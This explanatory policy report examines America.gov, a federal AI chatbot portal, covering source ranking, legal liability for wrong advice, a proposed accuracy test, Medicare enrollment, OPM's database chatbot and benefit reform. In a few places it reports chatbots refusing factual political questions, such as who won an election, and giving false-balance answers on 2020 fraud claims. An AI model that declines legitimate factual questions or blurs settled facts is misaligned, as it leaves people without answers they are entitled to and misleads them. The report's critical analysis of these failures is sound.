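Giving equal weight to both sides can also mislead. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an earlier test in which Anthropic's Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 vote "a complex political issue". The testers, who included a Republican election official from Philadelphia, rated this misleading because several official reviews had upheld Biden's victory.

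America.gov's standard is to report official sources faithfully. This works well for prices, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects them by a published method, but badly when the source is a political statement. Gounder points out that the site's health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who campaigned against vaccines before he became health secretary. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its page on vaccines and autism to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based statement, although large studies have repeatedly found no link. A chatbot that summarized and cited that page accurately could still mislead a parent.

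Official sources can also contradict each other. In January 2026 the White House published an account of the January 6 attack that treats the 2020 election as fraudulent, while the National Archives lists Biden as the winner. An instruction to use only official websites doesn't specify which of the two a search should prefer.

A better policy would combine attribution with a ranking of sources. The launch-day answer on climate change began "Federal climate-science pages say", so readers knew whose view they were getting. A ranking could put laws, court decisions, certified election results and regular statistics above speeches and press releases. On scientific questions, the chatbot could also note when an agency's page has recently changed or conflicts with the research it cites. Ranking sources also involves political choices, so GSA should publish the ranking and apply it the same way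 under every president.

This policy would sometimes embarrass the government. Democratic lawmakers quickly shared the launch-day answers, and Senator Adam Schiff called one "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration", according to The Straits Times. With the midterms five weeks away, the operators had an obvious reason to prefer that the portal decline such questions. But the administration's own July 2025 order on biased AI requires truthful answers to factual questions, which is hard to reconcile with refusing to say who won an election.

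### Who pays for a wrong answer

People who act on wrong official advice usually bear the loss themselves. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers insured their wheat after a local representative of the federal insurer assured them it was eligible. Published regulations excluded most of the crop, and after drought destroyed it, the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay.

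*Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) is closer to what happens on America.gov. Ann Hansen asked a Social Security employee whether she qualified for a family benefit. He wrongly told her no, and she left without applying. She applied successfully about a year later, but the Court refused to award the extra back payments she would have received if she had applied that day.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Staff relied on an outdated source and described a rule that Congress had since tightened. He lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled that officials' mistakes can't entitle anyone to money that Congress has not authorized. It did not rule out every claim based on bad advice, but successful ones are very rare. Suing for damages is also difficult, because the law that allows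 negligence claims against the federal government excludes those based on misrepresentation.

Congress has made some exceptions to the rule. Social Security can backdate an application if one of its employees gave the person wrong information. The IRS must cancel a penalty caused by its own incorrect written advice if the taxpayer asked in writing and gave accurate facts. The taxpayer still owes the tax. Both provisions refer to the agency's own officers or employees. A chatbot run by GSA probably does not qualify, so someone misled by America.gov could be worse off than someone misled by an agency employee.

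Businesses can face stricter treatment. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Wrongly telling people that they don't qualify for a benefit can do more harm than wrongly telling them that they do. People who are wrongly told they qualify usually lose only some time, because the agency corrects the mistake when they apply. If people don't apply because they were wrongly told they're ineligible, nobody corrects the mistake. GSA could reduce this harm by having the chatbot avoid saying flatly that someone is ineligible and give the official way to apply. Congress could go further by treating America.gov's answers like an employee's advice under the Social Security and tax provisions.

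### A test that would settle the question

GSA could measure the site's reliability with existing methods. It would take a random sample of real questions, remove personal details, and add more questions on subjects where mistakes have serious consequences, such as disability benefits and immigration. About 900 randomly chosen questions would be enough to measure an error rate near 10 percent to within about two percentage points.

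Specialists from the relevant agencies would write the correct answers before seeing the chatbot's, including every condition a person would need to know. Outside experts would then score the chatbot's answers without knowing which model wrote them. They would record which of the five failures occurred, whether the linked page supported each statement, and how much harm following the answer could cause. Agency pages can be wrong too, so the specialists should base their answers on laws and regulations where possible.

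The testers should ask each question at least three times, on different days and in different words. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is named for this kind of inconsistency. Three rounds of 900 questions would give 2,700 answers, which would take about 450 hours to score at ten minutes each. That is a small amount of work for a site meant to serve the whole country. Spanish and French would need separate samples.

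Testing neutrality requires a separate set of questions in matched pairs. Testers could ask whether grocery prices rose under Biden and whether they rose under Trump, or ask for the official record of a Democratic president's impeachment and of a Republican's. The chatbot should answer questions about each party equally often, and its answers should be correct. Testers should also ask about facts that the current administration disputes, because a chatbot that refused every question would still treat the parties evenly.

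The scores would be more useful alongside scores for USA.gov's search, its telephone line and an ordinary commercial chatbot on the same questions. If callers to a government telephone line get a wrong answer 15 percent of the time, a chatbot that is wrong 10 percent of the time is an improvement. GSA would have to repeat the test whenever it changes the models or their instructions, since the answers given on September 29 changed that same day.

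## Medicare enrollment as the leading example

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 or older and some younger people with disabilities. Oz runs it as head of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Medicare is a hard test for America.gov because the right answer often depends on a person's job, medicines and address.

### What Oz demonstrated and what the site offers

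FedScoop reported that Oz gave a demonstration at the launch but didn't describe it, so it is unclear whether he asked the working chatbot a question or previewed functions the site did not yet have.

At launch and in early December 2026, the site could explain Medicare and direct people to official websites, but it could not yet enroll them. Enrollment through the site was planned for early 2027. According to New Vision, Trump also said the site would eventually handle access to health benefits, which could mean anything from viewing a claim to changing a health plan.

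Oz has promoted simpler enrollment since he became eligible at 65 in June 2025. He made videos that month about signing up, beginning with the program's website, Medicare.gov, according to CMS's *Dr. Oz Turns 65, Launches Videos to Help Americans Navigate Medicare Enrollment* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *At HIMSS26, Dr. Oz, CMS officials push agentic AI adoption* (2026) later reported that he thought AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, could help people on Medicare make healthcare decisions.

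Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes CMS, made a bigger claim at another event on the day America.gov opened. He said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", Gounder reported. Even if that is true, choosing insurance is a different task, because a chatbot that explains diabetes very well can still be wrong about whether a particular clinic will accept a particular plan next year.

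### Signing up for the first time and choosing a plan each year

The promise that people will "enroll" through America.gov could refer to either of two tasks. One is joining Medicare, usually at about 65, through Part A, which covers hospital stays, and Part B, which covers doctors and outpatient care. CMS runs the program, but the Social Security Administration handles this step. It automatically enrolls most people who already draw Social Security benefits, and everyone else has to apply.

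The other task is choosing a plan, which people can do again every fall. They can stay in Original Medicare, which the government runs, and add a private Part D drug plan. Or they can get their benefits through a private Medicare Advantage plan, which usually includes drug coverage but may limit which doctors they can see.

| Situation | When to act | What the person can do | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
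| Turning 65 in March 2027 | December 1, 2026, to June 30, 2027 | Join Parts A and B | Social Security |
| Already on Medicare | October 15 to December 7, 2026 | Choose a drug or Medicare Advantage plan for 2027 | Medicare.gov or the Medicare telephone line |
| Already in a Medicare Advantage plan | January 1 to March 31 | Change plans once, or return to Original Medicare | Medicare.gov or the Medicare telephone line |
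| Missed the first sign-up | January 1 to March 31 each year | Join Part B, possibly at a higher price | Social Security |
| Leaving a job with health coverage after 65 | Within eight months of the job or coverage ending, whichever is earlier | Join Part B without a penalty | Social Security |

The two tasks are easy to confuse. CBS News' *Enrolling in Medicare?* is for people who already have Medicare and may want a different plan, but the rest of its headline is about what to consider "before the Dec. 7 deadline". Someone turning 65 in March could read that headline and think they had only days left to join, when their seven-month enrollment period had just begun.

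A chatbot could make the same mistake. In the fall, a search for "Medicare enrollment deadline" may well return official pages about the December 7 deadline first. If a visitor asks, "I turn 65 in March. Do I have to sign up by December 7?", the chatbot should begin with "No", give the June date, and explain why signing up by the end of February is better.

A person's first Medicare enrollment can limit their choices in later years, so an answer that covers only this year's premiums is incomplete. Many people in Original Medicare buy a private supplement, called Medigap, to pay the share of their bills that Medicare doesn't. For six months after someone aged 65 or older joins Part B, insurers can't refuse to sell them a policy because of poor health. After that, in most states, they usually can. Someone who starts in Medicare Advantage may therefore be able to switch to Original Medicare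 years later but unable to buy a supplement.

### A person who turns 65 in March 2027

A woman born in mid-March 1962 who doesn't yet draw Social Security can sign up for Medicare in March 2027, when she turns 65, or in the three months before or after it. If she applies by the end of February, Part B starts on March 1. If she waits until April, it starts on May 1. She could therefore lose weeks of coverage by waiting for America.gov to offer enrollment.

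She can safely wait longer if she has health coverage from her own or her husband's current job. Without it, missing the June deadline can make Part B permanently more expensive. The premium rises by 10 percent of the standard amount for every full 12 months that she was late. Since she can then normally join only between January and March, the result depends on the year:

- In early 2028 she is less than a year late and pays no penalty.
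- In early 2029 she is more than one full year late and pays 10 percent extra.
- In early 2030 she is more than two full years late and pays 20 percent extra.

The standard Part B premium for 2027 is $209.40 a month, according to CMS's *2027 Medicare Parts A & B Premiums and Deductibles* (2026). Her 20 percent penalty adds $41.88, which brings her monthly bill to $251.28. The penalty costs $502.56 a year, and she pays it for as long as she has Part B. It would probably be higher by 2030 because it is a percentage of the standard premium, which rises by $6.50 a month in 2027.

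The gap in coverage is a bigger risk than the penalty. If her coverage began in February 2030, she would have skipped 35 monthly premiums, worth $7,329 at the 2027 price, and the penalty would take more than 14 years to add up to that much. But for those 35 months she would have had no Part B to pay for doctors, scans or outpatient surgery, and one serious illness could have cost her far more than the premiums or the penalty.

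Someone who enrolled in Part B late because of bad official advice might get relief. The Social Security Act allows the government to correct a failure to enroll that resulted from a mistake by a federal "officer, employee, or agent". This provision is broader than the rule on backdating benefits, but it is unclear whether a mistake by a chatbot run by GSA would count.

### The facts a good answer needs

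The woman's question about signing up can have several correct answers, depending on facts that America.gov doesn't have when she arrives.

| Fact | What depends on it | Whether an anonymous visitor can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Job-based coverage | Whether she can delay Part B without a penalty | Yes, but she may not know whether her coverage qualifies |
| Medicines | What each drug plan would cost her | Yes, with exact names and doses |
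| Doctors | Which Medicare Advantage plans would suit her | She can name them, but insurers hold the lists of who accepts each plan |
| County | Which Medicare Advantage plans she can buy | Yes; the site's estimate of her location may be wrong |
| Income | Whether she pays a surcharge or qualifies for help with costs | Roughly, if the chatbot asks about the right year |

She can type in most of these facts without an account, so the chatbot should ask for them first. The common short answer, "You can delay if you have employer coverage," can do harm because retiree coverage doesn't count, and neither does COBRA, which lets people keep a former employer's plan at their own expense. If the employer has fewer than 20 workers, Medicare normally pays first, and the company's plan may pay very little for someone who hasn't enrolled in Medicare. A good chatbot would ask whether the job is current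 and how big the employer is before answering.

Income is difficult to account for because the surcharge for 2027 normally depends on the tax return for 2025. A single person with income just above $112,000 pays $83.70 a month on top of the standard premium. CMS estimates that such surcharges affect roughly 9 percent of people with Part B. Someone who has since retired on half that income can ask Social Security to use a more recent figure, but a chatbot that asked only about current income wouldn't mention the surcharge.

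A person's memory isn't reliable enough for some facts. About 99 percent of people on Medicare pay no premium for Part A because they have at least 40 quarters (about ten years) of covered work. A person with fewer than 30 quarters may have to pay $597 a month in 2027. An immigrant who has worked in the US for about a decade may or may not have 40 quarters, and only Social Security's earnings record can confirm it.

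If a person signs in, the portal could get that record, their tax return, and their current plan and prescriptions, though many people would hesitate to link a list of their medicines to a general government account. These records may still be incomplete. People who join Part B late because they were working usually need a form from their employer to confirm their coverage, and the planned service will have to collect that too.

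### Medicare.gov, the telephone line and free counselors

Choosing a plan also requires facts about the plans, which Medicare.gov provides in a comparison tool. Users enter their medicines, and the tool estimates what each plan would cost them. Those who sign in can also see a summary of their current coverage and reuse saved lists of drugs and pharmacies, according to Newsroom America's *Medicare Open Enrollment for 2027 Now Open, Ends December 7* (2026).

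The calculation matters because the plan with the lowest premium often isn't the cheapest overall. Suppose one drug plan has a $20 monthly premium and leaves a man paying $90 a month for his medicines, while another has a $55 premium and leaves him paying $15. He would spend $1,320 a year with the first plan and $840 with the second. Newsroom America also reported a $2,400 limit on what people pay for drugs in 2027. The limit applies only to drugs that the plan covers, so it wouldn't protect him from the full price of a medicine his plan drops.

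America.gov's chatbot probably can't do this calculation. The comparison tool produces its results from a database after a user enters a location and medicines, so a crawler that collects ordinary pages would not normally find those results. Until CMS connects the database to the portal, the best America.gov can do for someone choosing a plan is explain the choice clearly and link to the tool.

The official tool can also be wrong, and some people chose Medicare Advantage plans based on errors in its directory of doctors. CMS let them switch to another plan or to Original Medicare throughout 2026, according to the American Medical Association's *CMS puts patients first by extending enrollments for Medicare Plan Finder*. A chatbot that read the same directory would repeat its errors, and because it words each answer differently, CMS would find it harder to identify what people had been shown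 and offer them a remedy.

Medicare.gov also lists AI apps from outside developers. Its page *Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) apps* explains that a user picks an app, proves their identity through ID.me or CLEAR, and lets the app read their Medicare information and health records. These apps can already use personal records that America.gov's chatbot can't. But users have to check each app's privacy policy, and the apps depend on these commercial identity services, which the White House wants agencies to rely on less.

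People who would rather talk to someone can call 1-800-MEDICARE at any hour. Staff can ask follow-up questions and change a caller's plan during the call. GAO made 420 test calls in 2004 and got an accurate answer on 61 percent of them, an inaccurate answer on 29 percent, and no answer on the rest. Those results are too old to describe the line today, but they show that people also make mistakes with Medicare's rules.

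Free counselors from the State Health Insurance Assistance Program (SHIP) are probably the best choice for complicated cases. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, describes the program as objective, one-on-one help for people on Medicare, their families and caregivers. A counselor can read a letter from a former employer, notice that it describes retiree coverage, and explain why that changes the deadline. But each session takes a counselor's time, and appointments can be scarce in the fall. Congress kept SHIP's funding unchanged for fiscal 2026 after earlier proposals to cut it, but that fiscal year ended two weeks before the plan-choice season began.

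America.gov could make these services more effective. It is available at all hours, accepts questions in everyday language, and can explain Part B to someone who has never heard of it. People who already know the difference between joining Medicare and choosing a plan will need less of a counselor's time.

### The fall 2026 enrollment season

Medicare's open enrollment period began 16 days after America.gov launched, and CMS continued to promote its own website. In early October, Medicare.gov's home page, *Welcome to Medicare*, offered options to preview 2027 plans, log in or talk to someone. In November, six weeks after his demonstration at the launch, Oz appeared in a CMS message urging people to compare plans before December 7. The message directed them to Medicare.gov's comparison tool and the telephone line, and Newsroom America's account of it doesn't mention America.gov.

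One message isn't enough to conclude that CMS left the portal out of all its letters, emails and advertisements. But leaving it out would have made sense, because the enrollment season lasts less than eight weeks and sending people to America.gov first would have added a step for anyone ready to compare plans.

Most people on Medicare have a reason to make that comparison because premiums, covered drugs and lists of doctors change every year. Insurers usually describe the changes in a September notice. Alex Cottrill, who studies Medicare policy at the health research organization KFF, told CBS News that "there's really no one who can't benefit" from taking a look. America.gov lets visitors upload documents, so it could help someone understand that notice, but it would still have to send them elsewhere to find a better plan.

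How well the chatbot handled Medicare questions this season is unknown. GSA and CMS don't appear to have published how many people asked it about Medicare or how many complained, and no published test seems to compare its enrollment advice with that of the telephone line or SHIP counselors. Gounder's health questions are a poor substitute, because a chatbot may handle vaccine research well and still not ask how many people work for a visitor's employer.

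Complaints would be a slow way to find errors. Someone who picks the wrong drug plan will probably notice at the pharmacy in January, but a woman whom the chatbot wrongly tells in December 2026 that she can delay Part B may not find out until she retires in 2029 and Social Security calculates her premium. Before the next enrollment season opens in October 2027, CMS could find such errors sooner by testing the chatbot with questions about small employers, retiree coverage and birthdays on the first of the month.

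## Connecting agency systems to the portal, October to December 2026

In the two months after the launch, two agencies made visible progress toward connecting with America.gov. The State Department prepared its pilot for first passports, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) released a chatbot for federal workforce data that it plans to integrate with the portal. Both started without OMB's instructions on connecting services, which are due on December 28, 2026.

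For now, agencies seem to be joining the portal by negotiation. In the interview FedScoop covered in November, Bati said that as more agencies engage with the studio, it can work with them to "expose some of the services they have available". She came to the studio in July 2026 on loan from the State Department, where she has spent her whole 19-year federal career. Her contacts there may help explain why passports are ahead of other services, though the department had also spent years putting passport renewals online.

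### Forst's million hours

In the October speech in which Forst called America.gov his "moonshot", he said his first year at GSA was for experimenting and to "get people comfortable", and the next would be for emboldening people to take big steps. Will reported that Forst also said GSA would soon be able to claim it had "saved a million hours of work" in that first year. He probably meant work by government staff, because he said the savings left time for "the stuff we weren't getting to do". The figure is therefore little evidence of how much time America.gov saves the public.

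Bati said the greatest sign of success would be "the hours that we're saving Americans at home". Neither she nor Forst gave a number of visitors in the remarks that FedScoop reported, and the 100 million people in Kelly's post appear to be a target. A count of visits would be a weak measure anyway, because someone who gets unclear answers and asks the same question four times adds four to the total.

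Hours saved are harder to count. If each answer saves five minutes, a million answers would save about 83,000 hours, and it would take 1.2 billion answers to save 1 percent of the ten billion hours a year that the studio wants to reduce. A completed application could save much more time than an answer, so most of the potential savings depend on the functions due in 2027. GSA could measure the savings by timing people doing the same task with and without the portal, including those who give up or get it wrong.

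### A chatbot that queries a database

OPM's chatbot is called FWD Chat, short for Federal Workforce Data Chat. The agency released a test version to the public on October 7, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). People can ask, for example, how many federal employees the government hired last year or what the average salary is in each state. OPM built FWD Chat in about three months on GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model.

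America.gov looks for official pages that contain an answer, but FWD Chat calculates one from OPM's personnel records. The model translates the question into SQL, a language for giving instructions to databases. The query below, which uses invented names, would find the average federal salary in each state:

```
SELECT state, AVG(salary)
FROM employees
WHERE month = '2026-08'
GROUP BY state;
```

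The database averages the salaries in the August 2026 records by state, and the model describes the result in a sentence or two. To write the query, the model needs a description of what the tables and columns contain, but it doesn't have to read the records or do the arithmetic, which language models sometimes get wrong.

A database query can answer questions that no web page answers. OPM may never have published the average pay of federal nurses in Ohio who have worked for more than ten years, but a query could find it in seconds. Whether a nurse may keep her health insurance when she retires depends on rules, which are on web pages and not in a table of salaries.

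A database query can also go wrong in a different way, by returning an exact number that answers the wrong question. In October 2026, "last year" could mean calendar year 2025 or the fiscal year that had just ended. "Hired" might or might not include people who moved between agencies. The number will look equally precise whichever meanings the query uses.

Each successful answer in FWD Chat has a menu labeled "How was this generated" that contains the SQL query. People who know SQL can see which dates and kinds of hiring the query included, and an expert can rerun it on OPM's downloadable data. A link on America.gov is easier for most people to use, but it may not show which part of a page the answer came from. OPM could help people who can't read SQL by adding a plain sentence such as "This counts new hires from October 2025 to September 2026 and leaves out transfers."

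The chatbot can't yet combine data from different tables, which rules out many comparisons. It also lacks the data behind some charts on OPM's website, including those on administrative leave and recruitment. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, told FedScoop that the agency was paying close attention to questions the chatbot couldn't answer, because they show what to improve. Abigail Haddad, a data scientist who had tested an earlier version, repeated one of her queries and got a better result.

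Bernhard Kluger, an OPM official in the Obama administration, found that FWD Chat could not answer a politically sensitive question: how many probationary employees (those new to their jobs or recently promoted) the government dismissed in 2025, when the Trump administration fired many of them. Failing to answer is better than inventing a number, but a chatbot that reports a database accurately still omits whatever the agency chose to leave out, just as one that summarizes official pages repeats their omissions.

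### Joining two chatbots built on different models

FWD Chat uses an OpenAI model, while America.gov uses Gemini and Grok. The systems can exchange ordinary text, so the difference is not a serious technical obstacle. OPM and GSA have to decide how much each system does.

The simplest connection is a link that sends visitors who ask about the federal workforce from America.gov to FWD Chat. Alternatively, America.gov could pass the question to FWD Chat and show its answer on the portal. OPM could also open its database to the portal, so that Gemini or Grok would write the SQL and the OpenAI model would not be used. This would avoid running two models for one question, but OPM would lose the benefit of its work to get its own chatbot's queries and descriptions right.

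If America.gov passes questions on, it first has to recognize which ones belong to OPM. For example, it should send OPM "How many people work for the VA?" but not "How do I get a job at the VA?" As an illustration, if the portal chose correctly 95 percent of the time and FWD Chat correctly answered 90 percent of the questions it received, about 86 percent of workforce questions would get a right answer. GSA would therefore have to test the combined service as well as each part.

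If a visitor asks about average pay and then types "What about Texas?", FWD Chat can't interpret the second question unless America.gov also sends the first. If Gemini rewrites FWD Chat's reply in the portal's style, it could drop the date or change "new hires" to "employees". The portal could prevent this by showing the number, its definition and the SQL exactly as FWD Chat produced them.

The two services' policies could also conflict. FWD Chat might have a figure for how many people left an agency in 2025, while America.gov might refuse the question as political. The portal also promises that its AI providers don't keep what visitors type. Passing questions to FWD Chat would send them to OpenAI as well, so GSA would have to extend that promise to cover OpenAI.

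OPM's project is a fairly safe place to try this because the workforce data are already public. Connecting a database of benefit records would be much riskier, since a badly written query could return someone else's record. Instructing the model to show only the user's own record would not be enough protection. The database itself would have to block any request for another person's record, whatever query the model wrote.

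### The case for changing the systems behind the portal

On October 30, Robles reported on the proposal from former government technology leaders, which would change federal and state eligibility and enrollment systems as well as the website. Once someone files an application, it joins a queue, and the rest of the wait depends on the staff, software and rules behind the website.

The Department of Agriculture has already tried something similar for farmers. In 2018, a farmer visiting one of its county offices could face three doors, each for a different agency dealing with the same farm. Farmers.gov later gave farmers a single place to start online. *Anyone Who Promised Government Would Work Better Should Steal This Experience*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, concludes that this "helped but was a Band Aid".

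MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the government, similarly wrote that several administrations had issued orders on improving benefits applications, but there had been "almost no progress" in sparing people from applying to each federal agency separately. It also noted that Michigan and Minnesota had each created a single application for several programs.

A single application may hide duplicate work without removing it. If a state puts one form in front of two old eligibility systems, staff or software must copy the answers into both, and each system may require its own proof of income. A state can instead build one system that checks the family's income once and then applies each program's rules. Applicants might see the same form in both states, but the state with one system can decide much faster.

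Programs' differing definitions limit how far a state can take this. Under the housing department's definition, a veteran sleeping on a friend's couch is not homeless, but under the Education Department's definition his children in the same home are. Food assistance, Medicaid and housing aid also count income differently, so an income figure verified by one program may be no use to another. The July paper urging Congress to align these definitions came from Tech Viaduct, Robles reported. Tech Viaduct is a group of technologists and public servants preparing plans for the next administration, and its parent organization is a Democratic think tank. Arabella Crawford, who co-wrote the paper, said standard definitions would make it possible to build software that serves as a single point of access to benefits. On this view, Congress needs to simplify the law before a portal can deliver much.

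A common entrance can still help people while the slower reforms are under way. Rewriting definitions in several laws could take years, and replacing a state's eligibility system is slow and expensive. Faster decisions also don't help people who never apply. Digital Government Hub (2025), a library of research on public services, reports that someone applying for one benefit is probably eligible for another, and that separate applications are associated with lower enrollment among eligible people. It retells a 2019 example from the nonprofit Code for America, in which a young mother in Connecticut who had lost her job would need more than an hour to apply for food assistance alone.

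Small obstacles to signing up or signing in can also have large effects. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research organization focused on low-income families, points out that people who can't create an account or sign in have to call or visit an office instead. They also can't upload documents or renew their benefits online when it suits them.

### One application for food assistance

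The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, is a good test of both arguments. GSA's innovation program, 10x, explains that the federal government pays for most of SNAP, but state and local governments run it. The America.gov order can't require those governments to connect to the portal.

Suppose a father of two loses his job and asks America.gov for help buying food. Federal rules set the basic income limits and define his household, but states decide some things, such as whether to count savings. Each state also has to write the rules into its own software. The Beeck Center's *Benefit Eligibility Rules* (2022) warns that this duplicates work and leaves much of the interpretation and testing to whoever builds the system. Online forms also vary, according to Code for America's *The Benefits Enrollment Field Guide*. The chatbot therefore needs to find out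 where the father lives before it can give him useful instructions.

| Stage | Who handles it | What America.gov could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the program and filing | The applicant, usually through a state website | A clear explanation, the right link and an earlier filing date |
| Proving identity, income and expenses | The applicant and a state or county office | A list of papers now; automatic checks if agencies share data |
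| Interview | A state or county caseworker | Advice on what to expect |
| Decision | State software and a caseworker | Very little, unless the state changes its system |
| Renewal, often after 6 or 12 months | The applicant and the state | Reminders and a link to the right form |

Under federal rules, he can start an application with little more than his name, address and signature. If the state approves it, his benefits normally count from the day he files. If he qualifies for $600 a month, filing on the 5th instead of the 20th gets him about $300 more for the first month. America.gov could make that difference today by telling him to file before he has collected all his papers.

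After he files, the state generally has 30 days to decide, or seven if the family has almost no money. The critics' argument is strongest at this stage. The Texas Tribune (2024) described applicants who had to submit the same documents several times because the state said it had not received them. One single father waited more than a year for food stamps and got them only after an administrative appeal. He had already found the program and applied, so making those steps easier would not have helped him.

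A popular portal could even lengthen the wait. If an office can process 1,000 applications a week and America.gov raises the number arriving from 1,000 to 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 every week. After ten weeks, a new applicant waits an extra week.

States are also short of time to prepare. From January 2027, they must check many adults' eligibility for Medicaid twice a year and verify more people's work (Wolf, 2026, *Code for America and State of Maryland Partner to Streamline Medicaid Eligibility*). These changes, required by a 2025 law, H.R. 1, will keep many of the same caseworkers and programmers busy just as America.gov is due to start handling applications. The law also raised the states' share of SNAP's running costs and will make states with high error rates pay part of the benefits from fiscal 2028. A state could therefore have good reason to refuse applications that a federal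 chatbot helped fill in, at least until it has tested them for mistakes.

Automatic verification could speed up the slow work of checking applications without replacing every state's system. When someone applies, the state's software would check facts such as wages against an official source in seconds. Public Benefits Studio (2026), a GSA team, conducted 20 interviews about this idea between November 2024 and January 2025. It also studied existing tools, such as the National Verifier, which checks whether people qualify for discounted phone service. The team concluded that more federal verification tools could save years of work and millions of dollars. The U.S. Digital Service had earlier built a prototype that combined SNAP and Medicaid in one application and aimed for same-day enrollment. It describes the prototype as a template for states.

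Verification can miss recent changes, though, because employers typically report wages to states every quarter. The records may show the father's old salary for months after he loses his job, so he would still need to prove that the job had ended.

For SNAP, how people start an application is worth improving first, because good instructions cost little and people who file earlier receive more in benefits. But the largest delays are in state offices, and America.gov can't shorten them by itself. The federal government should offer states verification tools, and help paying for them, before it encourages a large increase in applications.

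### Google's product for agencies

In October, Google announced Gemini for government services, a product aimed at this office work. It can take in documents, translate official language into plain language, and help staff interpret policy and respond to the public. Federal, state and local governments can try a preview version, and Google says the Department of Health and Human Services already uses it, Will reported. The product connects to agencies' existing software and can use AI agents made by other companies.

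In a SNAP office, this kind of software could read the father's final pay stub, attach it to the right file and tell him at once if a page was missing. That would address the Texas complaint about lost documents more directly than a chatbot on the portal could. Using it to interpret policy is riskier, because software that misreads a rule about household size could repeat the mistake in thousands of cases, whereas a caseworker's mistake affects fewer families. Federal law requires public employees to make the final decision on SNAP eligibility, but an employee with a long queue may accept the software's suggestion without checking it.

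Google announced the product at its own conference, and the descriptions of it come from the company. Agencies could judge it by comparing processing times and error rates before and after they adopt it. The product would not automatically connect a state to America.gov, even though both use Gemini, because the two systems would still need an agreed way to send applications and return decisions.

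### What Congress has done

Congress does not appear to have held a hearing or passed a bill on America.gov between the launch and early December 2026. The closest action was the October letter from House Judiciary Democrats about Trump's use of Grok. The letter relies on the Presidential Records Act, which covers the president and his advisers. Questions the public submits to a GSA-run website would more likely fall under the Federal Records Act.

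People who want to change eligibility systems disagree about how much they need from Congress. Tech Viaduct wants legislation and funding for a common glossary of terms such as income and disability. If lawmakers can't agree on a single definition of a term, the group wants them to explain the differences clearly and have OMB map the conflicts. *Public Digital Infrastructure for a Safety Net That Delivers*, a November 2026 plan from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that a future administration could automate benefits and simplify enrollment under existing law.

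Both can be right about different parts of the work. An administration can already build verification tools, publish its rules in a form software can use, and offer both to the states. Congress would still have to align definitions set by law and pay for new state systems.
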